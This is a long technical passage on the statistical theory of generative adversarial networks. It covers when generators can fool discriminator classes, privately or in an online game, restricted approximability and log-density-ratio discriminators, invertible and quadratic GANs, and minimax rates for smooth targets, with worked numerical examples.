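$$\frac{\ell^*}{2} \ \le\ T(\varepsilon) \ \le\ C\, \frac{\ell^*}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{\ell^*}{\varepsilon} ,$$

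where $C$ is a constant and the lower bound holds for every $\varepsilon < 1/2$. A class is therefore sequentially foolable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

Bousquet and colleagues showed that every privately foolable class has finite Littlestone dimension, but left the converse open. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues proved the converse in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (2020), so the classes that can be fooled privately are the same as those that can be fooled in the game.

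Fooling a discriminator class privately can require far more data than copying the sample. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) showed that order $L \log L$ examples are enough to learn any class of Littlestone dimension $L$ privately, at a fixed accuracy. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) constructed classes of VC dimension 2 for which every private learner needs at least order $L \log L$ examples. Any private fooler can be turned into a private learner that uses a sample of the same order, so fooling these classes privately also takes at least order $L \log L$ examples, while the sample size required for copying does not depend on $L$.

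### Thresholds on a line

A threshold function outputs 1 when $x \ge \theta$ and 0 otherwise. The class of all thresholds has VC dimension 1, since for two points $a < b$ no threshold outputs 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$. The IPM for this class is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. A classical inequality shows that, with 99% probability, 265 samples from any distribution on the line are enough to bring the gap between the empirical and true distributions below 0.1, so a generator that copies the sample does very well.

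The class of thresholds on $[0,1]$ has infinite Littlestone dimension. Binary search gives a tree of any depth, with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 at the next two nodes, and so on. After $k$ answers, the possible thresholds still form an interval of length $2^{-k}$, so every path is consistent with some threshold.

The discriminator can use the same search to prolong the game forever. Suppose the target always produces the same number $x$, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Whichever half of the interval the generator gives more probability, $x$ lies in the other half with probability 1/2. The threshold at 1/2 then separates the generator from the target by at least 1/2, and returning it reveals only which half contains $x$. The discriminator continues inside that half. The generator loses a round at each level of the search with probability at least 1/2, and the search has infinitely many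 levels.

Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that thresholds on the real line cannot be learned privately either. On a domain of $n$ points, a private learner needs at least order $\log^* n$ examples, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to $n$ to reach 1 or less.

The proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find a large set of points on which the learner's average answer at a point depends only on how many training examples lie below it. An accurate learner mostly answers no at the low end and yes at the high end, so somewhere in between the average must rise by at least order $1/m$ from one gap between examples to the next. Moving the example at that step also moves the step, so the output reveals information about the example's location. Privacy limits how many locations an observer could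 tell apart to about $2^{m^2}$, up to logarithms in the exponent. On a large enough domain, the set contains more points than this limit.

The impossibility holds only with infinite precision. For thresholds on the $n = 2^{64}$ values a 64-bit number can represent, $\log^* n$ is only 5 and $\ell^*$ is 64. Ghazi and colleagues cite a private learner for thresholds whose sample size grows only slightly faster than $\log^* n$.

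Thresholds are also the only obstacle, by a theorem of Saharon Shelah that Alon, Livni and colleagues translate from mathematical logic. A class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when, for every $k$, it contains $k$ functions that behave like thresholds on some $k$ points. Single neurons that output yes when $w \cdot x + b > 0$ already form such a class, since varying $b$ produces every threshold along the direction $w$. A typical network with a yes/no output and exact real inputs can therefore be fooled by copying the sample, but not privately or in the game.

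### How the generator wins

The generator's strategy comes from online learning, in which a learner makes predictions one at a time and tries to do almost as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight. The shortfall is called regret. Here each point $x$ of the data space is a fixed rule whose prediction for each discriminator $f$ is $f(x)$.

If the data space has only $N$ points, the generator can start with equal probability on each. Whenever the discriminator returns $f_t$, the generator multiplies the probability of every point with $f_t(x) = 1$ by a fixed factor above 1 and rescales. This is the weighted majority algorithm, whose regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \log N/2}$ for a suitable factor. If the generator has not won by then,

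$$\varepsilon T \ <\ \sum_{t=1}^T \big(\mathbb{E}_P f_t - \mathbb{E}_{Q_t} f_t\big) \ \le\ \max_x \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x) - \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{Q_t} f_t \ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\, T \log N} .$$

The middle step holds because $P$ is a mixture of points, so it cannot do better than the best of them. The generator therefore wins within about $\log N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For thresholds on $2^{64}$ points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this upper bound is about 2,200 rounds, and the lower bound is 32.

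For infinite data spaces, Bousquet and colleagues use a learner whose regret depends on $\ell^*$ instead of $N$. Its prediction $g_t(f)$ need not be the average of $f$ under any distribution, so the generator may have nothing to submit. They resolve this with two cases:

- **Some distribution nearly matches the prediction.** If a distribution $Q$ satisfies $g_t(f) \le \mathbb{E}_Q f + \varepsilon/2$ for every $f$, the generator submits it. The reply $f_t$ then shows that the prediction was too low by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and the learner receives that correction.
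- **No distribution does.** By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a mixture of discriminators on which the prediction exceeds the average answer of every point, and hence of $P$, by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The generator finds this mixture without consulting the discriminator and tells the learner that the prediction was too high.

In both cases the regret grows by at least $\varepsilon/2$ each round. Since it cannot exceed $\sqrt{\ell^* T \log T/2}$, the game ends within about $(4\ell^*/\varepsilon^2)\log(4\ell^*/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For the $2^{64}$ thresholds this formula gives 260,000 rounds, far more than weighted majority needs. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues later proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{\ell^* T}$. Using their learner in the same calculation removes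 the logarithm from the bound, at least for finite classes.

The minimax theorem can fail for infinite classes. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) gives the example of a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player draws from, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The table of outcomes has the same triangular shape as the table for thresholds. Bousquet and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a learner whose predictions are regular enough for a more general minimax theorem to apply.

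### What the game leaves out

Both players have unlimited computing power. Suppose that the data are CIFAR-sized images, with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and that the discriminators are all the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between 0 and 1. Rounding the images to a fine grid changes every discriminator's average by at most 0.05, and the generator can then use weighted majority to win at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ within about 4 million rounds. But it would have to store a probability for each of more than $10^{8000}$ images. A GAN's generator is trained by gradient steps on its weights, which may not find the winning distribution.

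The round counts also depend on the discriminator being as unhelpful as possible. In the threshold game with a single hidden number $x$, a generator could put half its mass at 0 and spread the rest evenly up to 1. A discriminator that always returned the threshold with the widest gap would then return exactly $x$, and the generator would win in the next round.

Closeness is still measured only by the discriminators in $F$. For example, a class that contains only the threshold at 0 and its opposite passes all three tests, but it cannot distinguish the fair coin from a generator that outputs −5 and +5 equally often.

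Privacy does not guarantee variety either. Given a private distribution $Q$ that is close to $P$ under $F$, one can draw a sample of order $v/\varepsilon^2$ from $Q$ and publish only those points. The result is still private, because it depends on the training data only through $Q$, and still close to $P$ under $F$, just as a limited set of images can satisfy a neural discriminator.

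## Can matching the discriminator to the generator guarantee learning?

Linear discriminators cannot distinguish the fair coin from a generator that always outputs 0. This problem does not arise for the original coin generator, because it outputs only −1 and +1. With threshold q its mean is 2q − 1, so a linear discriminator with slope 1 gives a gap of |2q − 1| from the fair coin. This equals the Wasserstein distance between them, so for this generator class linear discriminators do as well as the full set of 1-Lipschitz functions.

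Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, turned this observation into a general condition called restricted approximability. A discriminator class $F$ satisfies it, for a target $P$ and a class of generators, if every distribution $Q$ that the generators can produce obeys

$$\gamma_L\big(W(P,Q)\big) \ \lesssim\ d_F(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \gamma_U\big(W(P,Q)\big) .$$

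Here $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ are increasing functions that equal 0 at 0, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Usually $\gamma_U(t) = t$ and $\gamma_L(t)$ lies between $t$ and $t^2$. The left-hand inequality ensures that a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, so the generator cannot miss much of the target. The right-hand inequality ensures that a large neural net distance implies a real difference between the distributions. If $F$ also has low complexity, a moderate sample is enough to estimate $d_F$. A generator that copies the sample would still pass the discriminator's test, but this is not a problem if the generator class excludes such generators.

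### The log-density ratio

To find a suitable $F$, suppose that $P$ and $Q$ have positive densities $p$ and $q$. Since $\log(q/p) = -\log(p/q)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\log\frac pq\Big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac pq\Big] .$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the average scores that the discriminator $\log(p/q)$ gives to samples from $p$ and from $q$. If $F$ contains that function, the neural net distance is at least the sum of the two KL divergences. If $F$ instead contains a function within $\epsilon$ of it everywhere, the bound falls by at most $2\epsilon$.

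KL divergence in turn bounds Wasserstein distance. Bobkov and Götze proved that if every 1-Lipschitz function of a draw from $P$ has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then $W(P,Q)^2 \le 2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ for every $Q$. Bai and colleagues therefore usually build discriminators that can compute $\log p - \log q$ for every pair of distributions in the generator class.

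Zhang and colleagues had already used the identity to bound KL divergence. They call $F$ compatible with the generator class if the log-density ratio between the target and every generator lies in the span of $F$, with an F-variation norm of at most some finite $\Lambda$. If scores lie in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, the oracle inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \ \le\ \Lambda\Big(\sqrt2\,\Delta \inf_G \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_G)} + 2\,d_F(P,\hat P) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}\Big) .$$

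The printed version lacks the $\sqrt2$ that Pinsker's inequality requires. The size of the generator class matters here, unlike in the bound on neural net distance. A larger class may contain a closer match to the target, but it also has more log-density ratios for $F$ to represent, which can increase $\Lambda$.

The condition fails when the data have no density, and it gives weak bounds when the density is sharply peaked. For example, two Gaussians on the line with standard deviation 0.01 and means 0.1 apart have a log-density ratio that is a line of slope 1,000. If the discriminators are lines of slope at most 1, $\Lambda$ is 1,000, the distance is 0.1 and the two KL divergences add up to 100. As the standard deviation shrinks to zero, the KL divergences grow without limit while the distance stays at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why the likelihood of test data can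 worsen during GAN training even as the loss improves.

### Gaussians and single neurons

Bai and colleagues begin with Gaussians whose means have length at most $D$ and whose standard deviations in every direction lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. The discriminators are single ReLU neurons $\max(v \cdot x + b, 0)$ with $v$ of length at most 1 and $|b| \le D$. For any two such Gaussians,

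$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\; W(P,Q) \ \le\ d_F(P,Q) \ \le\ W(P,Q) .$$

The factor $1/\sqrt d$ comes from differences in spread. Let $P = N(0, s^2 I)$ and $Q = N(0, t^2 I)$. The best neuron has $b = 0$ and $v$ of length 1, and its average is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ under $P$ and $t/\sqrt{2\pi}$ under $Q$. The neural net distance is therefore $|s-t|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, while the Wasserstein distance is about $\sqrt d\,|s-t|$. With $d = 1000$, $s = 1$ and $t = 0.9$, the two distances are about 0.04 and 3.2. A single neuron depends on only one direction, whereas $|x|$ depends on all of them, and its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by the full 3.2. Bai and colleagues point out that no discriminator that is a Lipschitz function of a one-dimensional projection can avoid this factor.

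Even so, the number of samples needed is no longer exponential in the dimension. The complexity of $F$ is of order $(D + \sigma_{\max}\sqrt d)/\sqrt m$. For Gaussians on the scale of $N(0,I/d)$, with $D$ about 1 and $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ bounded, the Wasserstein error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $d = 1000$, a constant times 100,000 samples is enough for an error of 0.1, whereas the empirical distribution of $10^{20}$ samples would still be more than 1 away from the true distribution.

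### Linear generators and quadratic discriminators

The log-density ratio of two Gaussians is a quadratic function, so quadratic discriminators are a natural match for Gaussian data. Feizi, Farnia and colleagues studied them in *Understanding GANs* (2017) after finding that ordinary GANs did badly on such data. They trained two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, whose networks each had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on 100,000 samples from a 32-dimensional Gaussian. In most runs the error in the covariance did not approach zero even after 20,000 passes through the data. Some runs oscillated, and others settled on different bad solutions depending on the initial weights.

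Their alternative, the quadratic GAN, has a linear generator $Gz$ whose noise $z$ has $r$ dimensions. It minimises the squared Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2^2$, which is the least average squared distance that mass must move. In one dimension, with data of variance $s^2$ and a generator of variance $t^2$, its discriminator has one parameter $a > 0$ and the objective is

$$\max_{a > 0}\ (1-a)\,s^2 - \Big(\frac1a - 1\Big)t^2 = (s-t)^2 ,$$

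with the maximum at $a = t/s$. This is exactly $W_2^2$ between the two Gaussians. In general the best discriminator for two Gaussians is quadratic, so excluding all other functions does not change the optimum under the true distribution. When $r$ is smaller than $d$, the best generator reproduces the $r$ directions in which the data vary most, which is the solution found by principal component analysis (PCA). On a finite sample, the optimum is PCA of the sample covariance.

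Restricting the discriminator greatly reduces the sampling error, even for the simplest generators. Suppose the data come from $N(0,I/d)$ with $d = 1000$, and the generator outputs $sZ$, where $Z$ has the same distribution as the data. Its only parameter is $s$, and the right value is 1. With an unrestricted discriminator, the squared distance from the training sample is

$$W_2^2(\hat P, sZ) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}|Y|^2 + s^2\,\mathbb{E}|Z|^2 - 2sc ,$$

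where $c$ is the largest average inner product $Y \cdot Z$ that any pairing of training points with draws of $Z$ can achieve. Since $\mathbb{E}|Z|^2 = 1$, the best $s$ equals $c$. But a fresh draw is almost at right angles to every training point. With 10,000 training points, its inner product with the best-aligned one averages about 0.12, so training to the optimum gives $s \le 0.12$. Quadratic discriminators give about 0.99 on the same sample.

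Feizi and colleagues showed that a GAN with an unrestricted discriminator converges only at the rate $m^{-2/d}$, even when the generator has one parameter and can match the target exactly. The squared $W_2$ error of the quadratic GAN is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to logarithms. When $r < d$, however, gradient steps never move the quadratic GAN's generator out of the subspace in which it started.

Quadratic discriminators are suited only to Gaussian data. *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (2018) shows that, with a linear generator, they compare only second moments. A fair coin with values ±1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so a generator that outputs draws from $N(0,1)$ reaches an objective of zero. The Wasserstein distance between the generator's distribution and the coin's is still 0.54, and more tosses will not reduce it.

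In *On optimal solutions of classical and sliced Wasserstein GANs with non-Gaussian data*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived the best generators for non-Gaussian data. In one dimension, the best linear generator $\theta_1 + \theta_2 Z$ under $W_2$, with $Z$ a standard Gaussian, has $\theta_1$ equal to the data's mean and $\theta_2 = \mathbb{E}[F^{-1}(\Phi(Z))\,Z]$, where $F$ and $\Phi$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the data and $Z$. For data uniform on $[-1,1]$, $\theta_2$ is 0.564, slightly below the data's standard deviation of 0.577, and the remaining $W_2$ distance is 0.12.

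In high dimensions they use the sliced Wasserstein distance, an average over one-dimensional projections. They prove that linear generators can bring this objective to zero as the dimension grows, even for non-Gaussian data. Since a Gaussian can achieve this, the objective must fail to capture the data's non-Gaussian structure in that limit. Their results assume access to the true distribution, so they don't establish how many samples are needed.

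### Mixtures and exponential families

For exponential families, linear functions of a few fixed statistics are sufficient. The densities are proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot T(x)}$, where $T(x)$ is a vector of statistics and $\theta$ is the parameter. Bai and colleagues take $F$ to be the functions $v \cdot T(x)$ with $v$ of length at most 1. Let $Z(\theta)$ be the constant that normalises the density, and suppose that the curvature of $\log Z(\theta)$ lies between $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every direction. Then

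$$\gamma\sqrt{2/\beta}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)} \ \le\ d_F(P,Q) \ \le\ \beta\sqrt{2/\gamma}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)} .$$

The factors of $\sqrt2$ follow from the proof, though the printed theorem omits them. For Gaussians with identity covariance, $T(x) = x$ and $\gamma = \beta = 1$, so the neural net distance is exactly $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, the distance between the means. If the data also lie in a region of diameter $D$, the Wasserstein distance is at most of order $D\sqrt\beta/\gamma$ times $d_F$. The printed bound mistakenly puts $D$ in the denominator.

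Mixtures of $k$ Gaussians with identity covariance are a direct test for mode collapse. If the means have length at most $D$, a network with one hidden layer can compute the log-density ratio, and the resulting distance satisfies

$$\frac{W(P,Q)^2}{D^2+1} \ \le\ d_F(P,Q) \ \le\ 2D\, W(P,Q) .$$

The complexity of $F$ is of order $\sqrt{kd \log m/m}$ if $k$, $D$ and the smallest allowed weight only affect constants and logarithms. Suppose 10% of the data come from a Gaussian at −5 and 90% from one at +5, and the generator produces only the second. The Wasserstein distance is 1, so the theorem guarantees a neural net distance of at least 1/26, or about 0.04. The actual distance is at least 4.8, the sum of the two KL divergences, so the guarantee is very conservative in this case.

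### Invertible networks

Bai and colleagues' main example is a generator with $\ell$ layers in which the noise, every hidden layer and the output have $d$ dimensions. Each weight matrix is invertible, with limits on how much it and its inverse can stretch a vector. The activation is a smooth version of leaky ReLU with a positive slope everywhere. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviations between $\delta$ and 1. A small $\delta$ lets the generator produce data close to a lower-dimensional surface.

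The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the output:

$$\log p(x) = \log \varphi\big(G^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\Big|\det \frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\Big| ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise. A small network can compute both terms:

- **Noise density.** The inverse $G^{-1}$ is itself a network with $\ell$ layers, which undoes the generator's layers in reverse order. The log density of Gaussian noise is a weighted sum of squares, so it takes one more layer.
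- **Determinant.** The derivative of $G^{-1}$ is a product of inverse weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes. The weight matrices contribute a constant to the log determinant, which the network can store as a single number. The slopes contribute a sum over the hidden units.

Computing $\log p$ therefore takes at most $\ell + 1$ layers and of order $\ell d^2$ parameters, and one further layer subtracts two such functions. With these discriminators,

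$$W(P,Q)^2 \ \lesssim\ \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \ \le\ d_F(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\delta^2}\Big(W(P,Q) + d\,e^{-10d}\Big) .$$

If training reaches a distance of $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ on the sample, then with high probability

$$W(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \big(\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}\big)^{1/2}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{gen}} = \sqrt{\frac{d^4 \log m}{\delta^4 m}} .$$

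With $d = 10$, $\delta = 1$, and the hidden constants set to 1, reducing $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ to 0.01 takes about 2 billion samples. Even with perfect training, the bound on the Wasserstein distance is then 0.1. The table compares this with a generator that copies the sample, whose error shrinks like $m^{-1/d}$, also with all constants set to 1.

| Dimension | Samples for a bound of 0.1, matched discriminator | Samples for a bound of 0.1, copying |
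|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 \times 10^9$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | $3 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{100}$ |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{3072}$ |

The theorem replaces an exponential sample requirement with a polynomial one, but that is still far more samples than any image dataset contains. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, thin data raise the requirement from 2 billion to about 30 trillion.

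The hidden constants can also be very large. Converting from KL divergence to Wasserstein distance introduces a factor of $L^2$, where $L$ is the generator's Lipschitz constant. If ten layers each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 2, $L^2$ can reach about a million. To keep the same guarantee, $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ must then be a million times smaller, which multiplies the required sample size by about $10^{12}$. Bai and colleagues treat these factors as constants because they hold the depth and weight bounds fixed.

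### Data on a thin surface

Photographs probably lie near a low-dimensional surface. To model such data, Bai and colleagues use injective generators, which map $k$-dimensional noise into $d > k$ dimensions without sending two inputs to the same output. Two such generators usually cover different surfaces, so the KL divergences between them are infinite and the log-density ratio does not exist.

They therefore add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\beta$ to both distributions, as Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed, and define a smoothed distance

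$$\tilde d_F(P,Q) = \inf_{\beta}\Big(d_F(P_\beta, Q_\beta) + \beta\log\frac1\beta\Big)^{1/2} ,$$

where $P_\beta$ and $Q_\beta$ are the noisy distributions. More noise makes the densities easier to compare but increases the penalty, and training can adjust $\beta$ along with the other parameters. Adding noise did not rescue Jensen-Shannon divergence on finite samples, but here the discriminator class is a network family of limited size, with complexity at most a polynomial in $d$ times $\sqrt{\log m/m}$.

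The discriminators must approximate the log density of the noisy output. The density at a point $x$ is an integral over every noise vector $z$ that could have produced $x$. For small $\beta$, nearly all of the integral comes from vectors near a single best $z$. The network approximately recovers that $z$ by inverting the generator layer by layer, then computes the slope and curvature of the integrand there and evaluates the corresponding Gaussian integral. The network's size is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\beta$.

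Bai and colleagues prove that $W(P,Q) \lesssim \tilde d_F(P,Q)$, so a small smoothed distance rules out large-scale mode collapse on the surface. Their theorem states that $\tilde d_F$ is at most a polynomial in $d$ times $W^{1/6}$, plus an exponentially small term, but the printed proof supports at best the power 1/10, up to logarithms. This correction weakens only the converse, that a good generator must have a small smoothed distance.

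### Small experiments

Bai and colleagues tested whether neural net distance follows the true error in practice. They trained Wasserstein GANs on a circle and on a spiral in two dimensions, where a sample gives a good estimate of the Wasserstein distance. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons. During training they repeatedly froze the generator, trained a new discriminator from scratch and compared the resulting distance with the Wasserstein distance on fresh samples. Both distances were large after 500 steps and fell together as the generator came close to the target, although neither target meets the theorems' assumptions.

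In ten dimensions, the target was a random two-layer invertible network, which made it possible to compute the KL divergence. The divergence started between 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. A KL divergence of 1 is still a noticeable error, equal to that between two identity-covariance Gaussians whose means are 1.4 apart. The distance measured with a freshly trained discriminator followed the KL divergence much better than the training loss did. To remove the effect of training, a second experiment compared pairs of generators that differed by small random changes in their weights. The correlation between the logarithms of the neural net distance and the summed KL divergences was 0.73 for the specially designed discriminators and 0.75 for ordinary fully connected ones.

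They conjecture from this that GANs trained on real data lack diversity because optimisation falls short, not because the sample is too small. They add that a well-trained discriminator can often tell GAN images from real ones, which suggests that training has not minimised the distance. But a generator class too small to contain the target would leave the same detectable difference. The ten-dimensional experiment cannot separate the two explanations because its target came from the generator class by construction. The experiments also use only two or ten dimensions, which leave little room for the exponential variety of images.

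### When the target is outside the class

The main theorems assume that some generator in the class produces the target exactly. *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* makes the same assumption in proving that gradient training can learn simple generators with polynomial time and data. Bai and colleagues note that some restriction on the generators is unavoidable because arbitrary networks could produce pseudorandom output.

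Bai and colleagues concede that real data probably violate the assumption that an invertible network produced them. Earlier experiments with such generators, called Flow-GANs, found that adversarial training made the KL divergence on real images very large. According to the theory, successful training would have made it small if an invertible network had produced the images, so they conclude that none did, but training may instead have been unsuccessful. More generally, they argue that the framework extends to targets outside the generator class, provided that the discriminator class $F$ approximates the log-density ratio between the target and every generator. That requires the target to have a density, and choosing $F$ requires some knowledge of the density's form.

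A small mismatch does not ruin the guarantee. Suppose that some generator $Q_0$ is within Wasserstein distance $\eta$ of $P$, that every discriminator is $K$-Lipschitz, and that $W(Q_0,Q)^2 \lesssim d_F(Q_0,Q)$ for all generators. If training finds the optimum $Q$, the oracle inequality and the triangle inequality give

$$W(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \eta + \big(2K\eta + 2\,d_F(P,\hat P)\big)^{1/2} .$$

For the invertible networks, $K$ is roughly $\sqrt d/\delta^2$. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 1$, unlimited data and constants set to 1, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a final error of about 0.26. With $\delta = 0.1$, the same mismatch allows an error of 2.5. As the data get thinner (smaller $\delta$), the generator class therefore has to match the data distribution more closely to guarantee the same error.

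Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, proved a bound that includes the mismatch from the start. If discriminator scores lie in $[-B,B]$ and TV is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2 \ \le\ \underbrace{\tfrac12 \sup_G \inf_{f \in F} \Big\|\log\frac{p}{q_G} - f\Big\|_\infty}_{\text{discriminator}} + \underbrace{\frac{B}{4\sqrt2}\, \inf_G \Big\|\log\frac{q_G}{p}\Big\|_\infty^{1/2}}_{\text{generator}} + \text{sampling error} ,$$

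where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value over all points. The discriminator term covers the worst generator in the class, so enlarging the class can increase it even while the generator term falls. Liang calls this interplay pair regularisation.

The generator term can make the bound loose even when the best generator is close to the target. If the best generator's log density is within 0.1 of the target's everywhere, its total variation distance from the target is at most about 0.05. With $B = 1$, the bound for the trained generator is 0.24 even without the other terms. The generator term is infinite if every generator in the class gives zero density to some region where data occur. For such cases, Liang has a second version that replaces the log ratio with $(\sqrt p - \sqrt q)/(\sqrt p + \sqrt q)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. But this function equals 1 wherever the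 generator's density is zero and the target's is not, so the generator term is $2B$ and the bound is uninformative for $B \ge 1$.

Enlarging the generator class until it contains the target creates the opposite problem. Jiao and colleagues use a class large enough to approximate any training sample, but they must require all discriminators to share one Lipschitz constant. Because such a class contains near-copies of the sample, restricted approximability fails unless the discriminator class grows too.

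The covering argument, however, proves this conflict only when the generator is much larger than the discriminator. In the earlier example, 520 million stored images were enough to satisfy every discriminator with a million parameters. A generator would need about 1.6 trillion weights to store that many CIFAR-sized images outright. Far fewer images might be enough in practice, but the argument does not prove that a generator about the size of the discriminator can satisfy the discriminator by storing images.

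## How fast can a GAN estimate a smooth or low-dimensional target?

Restricted approximability gives a polynomial sample size when the generator class contains the target or comes close to it. Statisticians usually assume something weaker, such as a smooth density or data on a low-dimensional surface, and ask how quickly the best possible method could learn such a target. Comparing a GAN's rate with that best rate separates the difficulty of the problem from the GAN's shortcomings.

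### The best worst-case rate

For a class of targets $\mathcal P$ and a distance $d_F$, the minimax risk is

$$\inf_{\text{methods}}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}\, d_F(P, Q) ,$$

where $Q$ is the distribution that the method returns after seeing $m$ samples from $P$. The minimax rate is the speed at which this number shrinks as $m$ grows. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the game between generator and discriminator.

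A coin shows why such limits exist. Suppose it lands +1 with probability either 0.5 or 0.505, and −1 otherwise, so that the two possible distributions are 0.01 apart in Wasserstein distance. After 10,000 tosses, the KL divergence between the distributions of the two possible records is about 0.5. By Pinsker's inequality, any rule for guessing which coin produced the record is wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two coins. A method whose error was always below 0.005 would identify the coin every time, so no such method exists. With four times as many tosses, the same argument holds for a distance half as large, so the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than $m^{-1/2}$ in the number of tosses $m$.

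For smooth densities the limit is usually slower. Let the target have a density on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions with smoothness $\alpha$, meaning that its derivatives up to order $\alpha$ have bounded mean square. Let the discriminators have smoothness $\beta$ in the same sense. Liang proved that the minimax rate is

$$m^{-\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2\alpha+d}} \quad \text{or} \quad m^{-1/2}, \quad \text{whichever is larger.}$$

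Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018) proved the same rate in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses* and showed that it still holds when the discriminators' derivatives have a uniform bound, which covers Wasserstein distance ($\beta = 1$). With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives $m^{-\beta/d}$, the rate of the raw sample. The rate changes to $m^{-1/2}$ at $\beta = d/2$, whatever the smoothness of the target.

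With $d = 10$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the exponent is 1/6, so halving the error takes $2^6 = 64$ times as much data. For the raw sample, the exponent is 1/10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much. The table extends the comparison to other targets.

| Smoothness of the target | Data to halve the Wasserstein error, d = 10 | Same, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the raw sample's rate) | 1,024 times | 1 million times |
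| 1 | 64 times | 2,048 times |
| 4 | 12 times | 49 times |
| 16 | 5.5 times | 8 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 4 times |

Smoothness helps a great deal in ten dimensions, but as the dimension grows, the density must be smoother for this to remain true. For a density with one bounded derivative on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the error takes about $10^{463}$ times as much data. The density would need 1,534 bounded derivatives to reduce that to 16 times as much.

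A GAN returns samples rather than a density, but Singh and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions and with unlimited computing power, this does not make its task easier. Drawing a very large number of artificial samples from a good generator and estimating their density gives a density estimate with nearly the same error as the generator. Checking how close the generator is to the target is also hard. Liang reports a follow-up proof that, when $\beta$ is below $d/2$, estimating the distance between two smooth distributions from samples is as slow as learning the distributions, up to a logarithmic factor.

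### Where the exponent comes from

The upper bound uses a Fourier series, which writes the density as a sum of waves. Each wave has a vector $z$ of whole-number frequencies, and its coefficient $p_z$ is the average of the wave over the distribution. The wave's average over the training points, $\hat p_z$, estimates $p_z$ with a squared error of at most $1/m$. Singh and colleagues study an estimator that keeps only the waves with frequency up to a cutoff $\zeta$.

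Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency. A discriminator with $\beta$ derivatives can therefore put only a small weight, of order $|z|^{-\beta}$, on a wave of high frequency. Up to constants, the squared distance between the target and the estimate is

$$\sum_{0 < |z| \le \zeta} |z|^{-2\beta}\, |p_z - \hat p_z|^2 \ +\ \sum_{|z| > \zeta} |z|^{-2\beta}\, |p_z|^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the sampling error. There are about $\zeta^d$ waves below the cutoff, so for $\beta < d/2$ this sum is of order $\zeta^{d-2\beta}/m$. The right-hand sum is the error from dropping the waves above the cutoff, which is at most of order $\zeta^{-2(\alpha+\beta)}$ because the target has smoothness $\alpha$. These two orders are equal at $\zeta = m^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$, and taking the square root gives the rate. For $\beta > d/2$, the sampling error stays of order $1/m$ however many waves the estimator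 keeps, which explains the $m^{-1/2}$ rate.

The best cutoff depends on $\alpha$ but not on $\beta$. Singh and colleagues used this to build an estimator that requires neither value. It chooses the cutoff by cross-validation and achieves the optimal rate for every $\beta$ at once.

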